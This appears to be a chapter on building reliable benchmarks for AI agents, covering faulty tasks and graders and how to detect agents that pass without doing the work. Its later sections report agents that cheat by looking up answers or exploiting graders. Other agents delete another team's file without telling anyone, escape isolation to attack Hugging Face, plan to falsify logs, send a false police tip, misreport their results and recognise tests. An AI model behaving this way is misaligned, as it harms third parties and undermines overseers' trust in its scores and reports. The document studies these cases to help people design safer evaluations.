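Testing agents on live systems avoids the work of building a simulation. *ClawBench* sets agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. But websites change, so a task may get harder from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to the agent. A test that lets the agent complete a booking also takes up a real appointment each time it runs. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, tests agents on email, scheduling and documents in simulated workspaces because mistakes on live services may be impossible to undo.

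Logs record what customers asked of human staff, but customers may ask an agent for different things, especially once they learn what it will agree to. A reasonable compromise for the refund desk is to take the mix of requests from the log, rebuild them with invented customers and orders, and have a language model play the customer, as τ-bench does. A short supervised trial with real customers can then show whether the mix was right.

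### ShellBench and Agents' Last Exam

Two 2026 benchmarks meant to test realistic work use almost opposite kinds of task. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with about 10.5 million requests to personal AI assistants, shared by users who had opted in. They grouped similar requests automatically and took the 250 largest groups. A language model read 100 requests from each, rejected 17 groups as incoherent, and wrote a scenario for each of the rest. Developers then built realistic workspaces around such scenarios, and human reviewers accepted or rejected the results.

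The finished benchmark has 100 everyday tasks. In the 90 that a language model grades, the typical request is 43 words and comes with 188 files, including receipts, calendar exports, saved web pages and records that contradict each other. To pass a task, the agent has to meet every criterion, such as leaving private information out of an email. Koc and colleagues tested 19 models in up to five scaffolds each. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 62.5%. Across all combinations of model and scaffold, 42.9% of attempts passed.

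We can't conclude from those figures that assistants fail at half of what people ask them, because the tasks come from the most common groups of requests but count equally, however many requests each group contained. The review process also screened tasks for difficulty, using trial runs by two strong models. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Vincent Koc said his team wanted a distribution of tasks that gave "good signals on how the models were performing". That is a reasonable aim for comparing models, but choosing tasks this way tends to make them less representative of actual use. Outsiders can't correct for this by reweighting the tasks, because the request data and its statistics are private.

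In one ShellBench task, the success rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. The task asks for a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and timetable, and for the names of the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but met all nine criteria in only 220 (26%). Most of the rest failed only because they didn't name the right files. Someone who just wants dinner can nearly always rely on the agent, but an accountant who has to justify a decision from records usually can't. The designer therefore has to know who will use the agent before defining success.

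For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) started from occupations instead of requests. They used the US government's classification of jobs to define 55 fields of computer-based work, from law to manufacturing, and asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already finished, which had often taken days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, of which 150 are public. The best combination of model and scaffold in the paper, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24% of the tasks in the public test and none in the hardest group. Newer models have been released since, so current agents may do better.

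*Agents' Last Exam* aims for breadth, and one of its three groups of tasks includes at least one task from each of the 55 fields. A field with a few thousand workers can therefore count as much as one with millions. The benchmark can help an engineering firm judge whether agents are ready for whole projects, while ShellBench is closer to a personal assistant's daily work. Neither gives a success rate for a particular workplace, but a buyer could use the public tasks that resemble its own work and weight them to reflect that work.

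### Keeping the easy tasks

Sun and colleagues reject small tasks. They consider applying a colour filter in a video editor too narrow, but moving a running cheetah into footage of another race suitable, because it combines several skills. This is a sensible choice for a capability test, since a task that every agent passes costs money to run and doesn't help rank them.

In a reliability test, the same choice removes much of the information the user needs. The refund agent gets 99% of ordinary returns right, but ordinary returns still account for 14 of its 40 daily failures, more than any other kind of request. A test without them would give a success rate of 95.7% on the other 600 requests and no information about the 1,400 ordinary returns. It might also lead the developers to work on the wrong problem, because raising the success rate on ordinary returns from 99% to 99.9% would prevent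 more failures than making the agent perfect at partial refunds.

Easy tasks matter even more as the reliability target rises. If the shop allows one failure a day in total, the agent must succeed on at least 99.93% of ordinary returns, even if it never fails at anything else. Distinguishing a 99% success rate from 99.93% takes many ordinary returns, each run repeatedly, but short tasks tend to be cheap. A run of *Agents' Last Exam* with a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts at ShellBench cost an estimated 19 cents each.

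## Writing tasks and graders whose verdicts are correct

Suppose 2% of a benchmark's tasks have a wrong answer key, and the grader therefore fails every run on them, including the correct ones. With 10,000 runs spread evenly over the tasks, three agents would get these results:

| True success rate | Score | Recorded failures on sound tasks | Recorded failures on faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 3,920 | 200 |
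| 99% | 97.0% | 98 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 10 | 200 |

The faulty tasks hardly affect the weakest agent's results, but they account for 95% of the strongest agent's recorded failures. The strongest agent fails a tenth as often as the second agent but scores less than a point higher. Running each task more times doesn't help, because the answer key is wrong every time. The online shop needs a 99.95% success rate before its refund agent can work alone, but a single faulty task in a set of 500 produces a failure rate of 0.2%, four times what the shop can allow.

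Graders also pass runs that they should fail. If a grader fails a share $a$ of correct runs and passes a share $b$ of incorrect ones, an agent with a true success rate $p$ gets the score

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

A tester who knows $a$ and $b$ can in principle solve this for $p$, but the correction is too sensitive to small errors in $a$ to be of much use with a very good agent. With no false passes, a score of 97.9% means a true success rate of 99.9% if $a$ is 2%, but 99.4% if $a$ is 1.5%, and the second rate means six times as many failures. The tester has to repair the tasks and graders instead.

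### Platinum benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, reading, common sense and similar skills. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed faulty questions, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

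They removed 662 of 3,662 questions, or 18%. More than half of those came from one set of questions about photographs, which often could not be answered from the picture. Without that set, the share was 10%. On eight of the other fourteen benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the cleaning. Two logic benchmarks that a program had generated needed no corrections.

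Vendrow and colleagues call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score is attainable and every recorded error is the model's own. They tested 24 models available in January 2025, and some of the remaining errors were basic. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Asked what "it" was, they chose the coffee. Asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in about a fifth of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Every model made at least one error on the 274 cleaned questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These models are long out of date, and current ones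 may well pass.

The argument Vendrow and colleagues draw from this has held up better than the results. Researchers usually introduce a benchmark when models score below 50%. Once scores level off around 90% to 95%, they call the benchmark saturated, blame the remaining errors on bad questions, and move to a harder one. Developers therefore have no reason to improve from 95% to 100%, and nobody learns which of those errors are real model failures. A platinum benchmark stays useful until models answer every question correctly.

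The method misses any question on which all the models agree with a wrong answer key, so the number of faults it finds is a minimum. Human correction also introduces errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another team's corrected version and found one where that team's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Removing every ambiguous question is also a doubtful policy for agent benchmarks, because real customers often make ambiguous requests. A refund test should include a customer who writes "send back the blue one" after buying two blue shirts. The designer can keep such a request if the correct response is clear. In this case, the agent should ask which shirt the customer means before changing anything.

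### What corrections did to τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline half of τ-bench, a popular benchmark, because of errors that Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues had found. When they compared results on the full and cleaned sets, accuracy was higher on the cleaned set for all agents, and predictability and safety were higher for almost all. Predictability improved most noticeably, because an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if a wrong answer key causes its solution to be marked as a failure.

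Removing bad tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. This makes sense at least for consistency, because an agent that fails a task every time due to a wrong answer key counts as perfectly consistent, and removing the task needn't raise its score. Designers therefore can't assume that bad tasks lower every reliability score.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a second audit, which found 25 faulty tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The two audits are not fully independent of the reliability study, since several people worked on both that study, by Rabanser's team, and the Kirgis paper. But Kirgis and colleagues learned of Cuadron's findings only after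 finishing their own analysis, and both audits found many of the same faults.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the original 50 raised the average chance of passing a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The average agent passed about 10.4 of the original tasks all five times, and 10 of those were sound, so agents almost never passed a faulty task reliably.

### Finding faulty tasks from patterns of results

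Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that better agents failed more often than worse agents did. They then used a model to judge from the logs whether the grader's verdict was right, and checked the model's findings by hand.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turn the second of these clues into a statistical method. They arrange the results in a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for each answer. An average score makes sense as a summary if the questions all measure one underlying ability. In that case, models that do well overall should also do better on each single question. For question $j$, with results $X_j$ and the models' total scores $S$, the correlation

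$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

should be positive. If it is negative, the strong models are failing a question that the weak ones pass, and an expert should look at it. Truong and colleagues use two further signals, both based on how a question correlates with each of the others.

Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% of them were faulty. On GSM8K, correcting the faults moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second. Many of the faults in GSM8K lay in the grader, which could reject "$4.00" because the answer key was "4", as the team explains on the Stanford AI Lab blog. When OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of those it flagged as invalid were invalid.

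The method takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it assumes that all the tasks measure a single ability. A refund agent needs to be helpful and also to refuse requests that break the policy. If the most helpful agents refuse too rarely, a good refusal task can correlate negatively with the total score. The statistics are also useless for a task that every agent passes or every agent fails, and an easy reliability benchmark has many tasks that nearly every agent passes. They are best used to decide which tasks to inspect first.

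### Tasks that an idle agent can pass

Searching among failures finds keys that are too strict but misses tasks that are too easy to pass, which τ-bench also had. In 38% of the original airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks and thereby outscores an agent built on GPT-4o.

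Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from faults like this. It separates two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven broke the first requirement, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

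Some of the faults came from the environment. In OSWorld, which tests agents on computer use, websites changed after its release and broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. This lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Other faults came from the grader. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the shape or memory layout, so they overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench, which asks agents to break into websites, gave credit for one kind of attack if a "sleep" command appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. This inflated results by 32.5 points until the researchers applied the checklist and fixed the grader.

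A checklist helps only if designers answer it candidly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research, for example, goes through the checklist and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

The idle agent is a serious problem for the refund desk, since the policy rules out 9% of the shop's requests. In those tasks, the designer can require evidence of work, such as looking up the order and telling the customer the right reason for the refusal. Each refusal task can also have a twin in which one changed detail, such as the purchase date, makes the refund legitimate. An agent that refuses everything will then fail one task in each pair.

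### Choosing a grader

Each kind of grader has its typical mistakes.

| Grader | Typical false pass | Typical false failure | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of a database | Agent does nothing, or breaks a rule that leaves no trace | Another correct final state | Run solutions with one step missing or one value changed |
| Hidden tests | Incomplete work that the tests don't cover | Correct work that differs from the reference | Remove parts of the reference solution; try other correct ones |
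| Rubric (a list of criteria) | Nobody listed an important requirement | A criterion that the request doesn't imply | Have a second expert write the criteria independently |
| Human expert | Plausible work with a hidden error | Personal preference, or a slip | Have two people grade separately; plant known answers |
| Model judge | Confident claims, near-misses, empty replies | Correct answers in other words | Compare with human verdicts; repeat identical inputs |

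In the largest recent comparison, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) ran solutions of known quality through the official graders of six benchmarks, including τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The τ²-bench grader made no mistakes on 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing but caught only about half of the near-misses, such as a solution with one step missing. The remaining 24 tasks required no change to the database, and on 23 of them an agent that did nothing got full marks.

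Checking the database is still a good choice where the outcome matters most, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. But the final state doesn't show whether the agent asked the customer to confirm. The designer needs a second check on the conversation for that, and its result shouldn't be able to override the database check.

Hidden tests have sometimes checked for things that the task instructions left out. OpenAI selected 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and had at least six engineers review each one. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults, even though three experts had approved every task before release. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned. Another task described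 one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI's automated review found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, its human reviewers found 34.1% broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, so some broken tasks can still be passed. Human reviewers were more than twice as likely as the automated review to identify weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as a task's main fault.

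Careful writing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues considered the tests in another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, the strongest they examined, because the developers wrote them by hand to accept any working solution. But on 36 of 106 tasks, the tests gave full marks to the reference solution even with a block of its changes removed. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed faults in 27 of 82 graders in *Agents' Last Exam*. One gave full marks to a customer database in which every transaction belonged to "unknown customer".

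Rubrics suit work with no single correct result, such as a report or an email, but the judge's errors add up when an agent must meet every criterion. If a judge is right about each of nine criteria 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail about 9% of perfect answers. A short list of criteria that the user would insist on is safer than a long one.

Human experts can notice things that nobody thought to test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so they are most valuable for checking the other graders.

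A model judge is cheaper and can read any kind of output. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, one model judge grades all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the same answer twice at its lowest randomness setting, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. An agent that gave identical answers every time would therefore look inconsistent on about one task in seven. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numerical errors of up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

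Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. This is their reply to critics who see an infinite regress in using models to judge models, since someone must then judge the judge. Their argument is probably right for a narrow question, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation, but less so for whether a report is good. Kirgis and colleagues advise giving the judge the full instructions and log, refining its rubric on one set of examples, and comparing its verdicts with people's on another set. A sensible rule for a reliability benchmark is to grade with a program wherever one can decide the matter, and to use a model judge only for the rest.

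Designers increasingly have models write the grading programs as well. Model-written graders tend to be too strict, whereas official graders are more often too lenient. Zhang and colleagues first compared eight set-ups for writing graders on Terminal-Bench, and the best produced graders that accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### Validating a task before release

The following order puts the cheap checks first. Most of them adapt the tests that Zhang and colleagues applied to existing benchmarks.

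1. Ask two people who didn't write the task to solve it, using only what the agent will see. If they reach different results, clarify the request or accept both results.
2. Run the reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment. The grader must pass it.
3. Run an agent that does nothing, and one that only claims to have finished. The grader must fail both.
4. Leave out one step of the reference solution at a time, and change one value at a time, such as the amount of a refund. The grader must fail every version that breaks a requirement. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and *Screen2Bench* (2026) uses it to check graders for computer-use tasks.
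5. Run correct solutions that look different: steps in another order, an extra lookup, the same answer in other words. The grader must pass them all.
6. Switch off each of the grader's checks in turn. If no test solution gets a different verdict, add one that depends on that check.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least three times, on different dates if the task involves dates. Verdicts must not change. The team behind *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, found date-handling bugs by replaying altered runs through its grader.
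8. Try the task on several agents of different strengths. Read every failure by the strongest ones, and look for tasks that weaker agents pass more often.
9. Read a random sample of the passes too, including some that took unusually few steps. These may reveal a missing check or an agent that is cheating.
10. Have a third person settle any disagreement about a verdict. After changing a task or grader, start again from step 2 and give the task a new version number.

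Reading every failure is practical when agents are good, because an agent that scores 99% over 2,500 runs leaves only 25 failures to read. False passes are much harder to find by reading runs. If the grader had wrongly passed another 25 runs, a random sample of 100 passes would contain only one of them on average, so most false passes have to be found in steps 3 to 6.

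## Detecting agents that pass without doing the task

An agent can pass a task without having the skill the task tests. Apart from accidental grader errors, this happens in three ways. The answer may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The agent may look up the answer during the run. Or it may exploit the grader, for instance by writing a program that works only on the inputs it knows the grader will use.

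An agent cheats, or reward hacks, when it passes the grader without doing the task as intended, either by looking up answers or by exploiting the grader. Contamination doesn't count as cheating, because the agent takes no shortcut during the run. All three make the score misleading, but they leave different evidence.

### Signs in the logs

Contamination is the hardest to detect, because the only unusual thing in the log may be an answer with little work behind it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known solution, which uses 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted that solution and got full marks, though its log showed no attempt to search for one.

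Fresh tasks are a better test than logs, because a strong agent might solve an easy task with little visible work. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a method that solved 43.2% of the older SWE-bench tasks solved less than half that share of newly collected ones, with identical settings. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks but 14.9% of tasks from private commercial code. The new and private tasks may have been harder, though, so neither drop measures contamination alone. A cleaner comparison changes only a task's details, such as the customer, order number and amount in a refund request. If an agent does well on the published version and badly on the altered copy, difficulty can't explain the gap.

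Lookups are easier to find because the agent has to search for something. A language model reading the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found agents that had searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task. A query that names the benchmark or quotes the task is a strong sign of a lookup, while a query about a general technique is ordinary research.

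An agent that exploits the grader may read or change files that the task doesn't require, or submit work that fits the visible tests and nothing else. Reading a file proves little by itself. Shao and colleagues therefore require three pieces of evidence before they call a score misleading: the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but ignores it fails the second condition. When the researchers can also run the task with the shortcut removed, they measure the inflation as

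$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ the score on the same task without it. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, in the cases they could compare. Those cases already involved a shortcut, so the range doesn't describe a typical benchmark score.

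### Pass rate and honest solve rate

In the security company Dreadnode's study *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent attacks a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles come from past competitions, so solutions are online, and the agents could search the web. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs.

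The researchers audited every run in four stages. A language model first read the log and gave a verdict. The model tended to miss things in logs of more than 100 messages, so a program then searched for suspicious patterns, such as a query containing a competition's name. The model reviewed any case where the two results differed, and a person settled any cases still unresolved.

With no instruction about cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. If $H$ is the number of honest passes, $C$ the number of cheated passes and $n$ the number of runs, then

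$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{H + C}{n} = \frac{132 + 78}{506} = 41.5\%, \qquad \text{honest solve rate} = \frac{H}{n} = \frac{132}{506} = 26.1\%$$

Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The new figure is higher partly because it counts any search that names the puzzle or competition, even if the agent found nothing useful, and no rule prohibited searching in these runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute found rates between these on its own hacking tasks, which do have rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those are shares of all runs, successful or not, and the comparable figure in the Dreadnode study is 33.0%.

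Kouremetis and colleagues also tried two warnings. The standard one told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own files. The severe one added that the test was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with attempted cheating fell to 18.6% with the standard warning and 8.5% with the severe one. Four of the models show how differently agents responded:

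| Model | No warning: honest + cheated passes | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 + 11 | 20 + 0 | 14 + 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 + 8 | 9 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 + 4 | 17 + 0 | 16 + 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 2 |

The researchers recommend the honest solve rate as the measure of real capability, but the results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that it can understate capability. Without a warning, the model solved 8 of the 23 puzzles honestly and passed another 11 by cheating. With the standard warning, it solved 20 honestly. It must have been able to solve many of the puzzles it cheated on, so its original pass rate of 83% was a better guide to its ability than its honest solve rate of 35%. To learn whether an agent that cheated could have solved the task honestly, the tester has to run the task again with the shortcut closed.

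Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four puzzles. The jump from 8 to 20 and the effect of the warnings on cheating across all models are both far larger than that, but the small changes for Qwen3 Coder Next may be due to chance.

### High scores on visible examples

An agent can also fit its work to the examples it has seen, without tampering with the grader or looking anything up. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. In tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent received a written description of what a customer wanted and two example cases, on which it could test its program and see the scores. When it finished, the researchers froze the program and ran it on six cases the agent had never seen.

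*AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that 11 of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts, so a high score on the visible cases did not indicate a better program.

One of the programs, written by a Qwen model, was supposed to answer questions about databases. It had 2,073 lines and scored 96 on the visible cases at the end of development, but it worked by recognising phrases from the two examples and running queries prepared for them. It failed all six unseen cases, five of them almost immediately because it didn't recognise the kind of request.

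Cheating explains only part of the fall from above 90 to 9.9. Wang and colleagues wrote the unseen cases partly to test requirements that the examples left out, and many of the delivered programs crashed or ran out of time. Cheating and these other failures would disappoint a customer equally, but the developer would need to fix different things. The coding agents' own accounts are also unreliable. In 6 of 42 final reports, the agent stated results that contradicted its development log.

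Hidden cases are most useful when they cover something new. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that on programming puzzles, hidden tests caught few cheats that a model reading the logs had missed, at least when the cheating was unambiguous. A refund benchmark could give developers a few sample requests and test the agent on combinations those samples don't contain, such as a partial refund on an order paid in two currencies.

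### Cheating as a kind of unreliability

Finding a published solution online ruins a test of hacking skill, but an employer might be pleased with an agent that found a ready-made fix instead of writing one. Disabling a failing check, by contrast, does harm both at work and in a test. A designer who wants to learn about reliability should therefore remove the shortcut's effect on the score and also record what kind of shortcut the agent took and whether it broke a rule.

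Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating directly. In December 2026, the security company published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios, each an ordinary job that offers a shortcut. The models' average rates of cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

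Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, since an agent may cheat in one run and not in the next. The margins of error are still wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the benchmark can separate the best models from the worst but not rank models with similar scores. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

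These rates can't be applied directly to deployed agents, because every test scenario offers a shortcut and most real requests don't. Suppose that one in a hundred of the online shop's 2,000 daily refund requests offers one. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time when offered a shortcut would cheat about once a week, and one that cheats 62.8% of the time would cheat about 13 times a day. The designer therefore also needs to estimate how often shortcuts come up in real requests.

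Cheating is also more likely than an ordinary mistake to escape review, because the result looks right. At the refund desk, 4 of the agent's 40 daily mistakes got past the employee. If half of the 40 came with a false note saying the agent had checked the policy, and the employee caught only 30% of those instead of 90%, a total of 16 mistakes would get through each day.

How often an agent cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents that shared records of their work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the rate of cheating again was 70% for agents that had earlier seen an accepted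 cheat and 32% for those that had seen an empty record. If the shop's agents can read each other's past cases, a benchmark that tests each agent with an empty history may understate the risk, so some runs should include a history with a bad refund that nobody corrected.

### Tests that affect the outside world

An agent that looks for shortcuts may look outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a supposedly offline environment. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could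 fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, so they researched how to falsify their own logs. Reviewing logs is one of the main defences against cheating, but in this case expecting a review gave the agents a reason to tamper with the logs.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police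 site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

A faulty task can lead to this kind of behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

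Several design rules follow from these cases. Testers should let the agent report that it is stuck and give it credit for doing so when the task is impossible. The grader, answers and logs should be on a separate system that the agent can't reach or change. Runs should not share storage unless the benchmark is studying cooperation. Network access should be off by default, with simulated websites for tasks that require browsing, and testers should get the owner's permission before running any test on a live site. Someone should also watch for unexpected connections during the test, because a message sent to the police can't be undone when a review finds it two months later. An attempt to leave the environment should count as a serious failure even if the agent later completes the task.

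### Countermeasures and their costs

| Measure | Works best against | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Contamination and lookups | Outsiders can't check the tasks for faults |
| Regenerated tasks | Contamination and lookups | Constant work; difficulty may change between versions |
| Isolated environment | Lookups, tampering and outside harm | Less realistic; expensive to build and maintain |
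| Warnings in the instructions | Lookups | Agents may obey only because the warning mentions a test |
| Log review | All kinds of cheating | False alarms and many hours of reading |

A designer can keep most tasks private and release a sample. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a coding benchmark, published 24 of its 100 tasks. Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, whereas OpenAI could read the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken. Nearly half of the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come with deliberately lazy, adversarial or unconventional solutions that the grader has to classify correctly before release, which partly makes up for the lack of outside checks. Private tasks can still leak each time a tester sends them to a company's model.

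Generating new tasks takes little work for the refund desk, where a program can fill a template with new customers, orders and amounts and calculate the correct refund. It takes much more work for projects that took an expert a week. If new tasks vary in difficulty, the designer should run some old and new tasks together, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

Isolation prevents cheating rather than detecting it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Kouremetis and colleagues' summary, hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7% but didn't eliminate them. Testing a web-research agent in isolation also requires someone to build and update a realistic copy of the web.

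Warnings take almost no effort to add, but they reduced web searches much more than attempts to find the answer on the test machine. Seven models that had not probed the machine without a warning began to do so under the severe warning. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

Log review is necessary because agents don't reliably report their own cheating. AISI found that, when asked, the models it tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A model can do the first reading of the logs, but it raises many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of cheating but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

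False alarms are a bigger burden when cheating is rare. Suppose 25 of 2,500 runs involve cheating, and a model catches nearly all of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs. A person then has about 150 logs to read, and about five out of six are from honest runs. At ten minutes each, that takes 25 hours, which is practical for a benchmark published once a year but not for one that a company runs on every update. A reasonable compromise is to read every flagged log before a major release and a random sample at other times, and to publish the size of the sample.

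The results should include the pass rate, the honest solve rate and the share of all runs in which the agent tried to cheat. They should also include the rules the agent was given. Failed attempts to cheat should be counted, because an agent that tries to alter a payment record and fails is still unsafe to leave alone. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should treat a pass obtained by cheating as a failure.

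### When the model recognises the test

An agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. It may search for the benchmark and its answers, or follow rules more carefully than it would in deployment. Some agents may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark.

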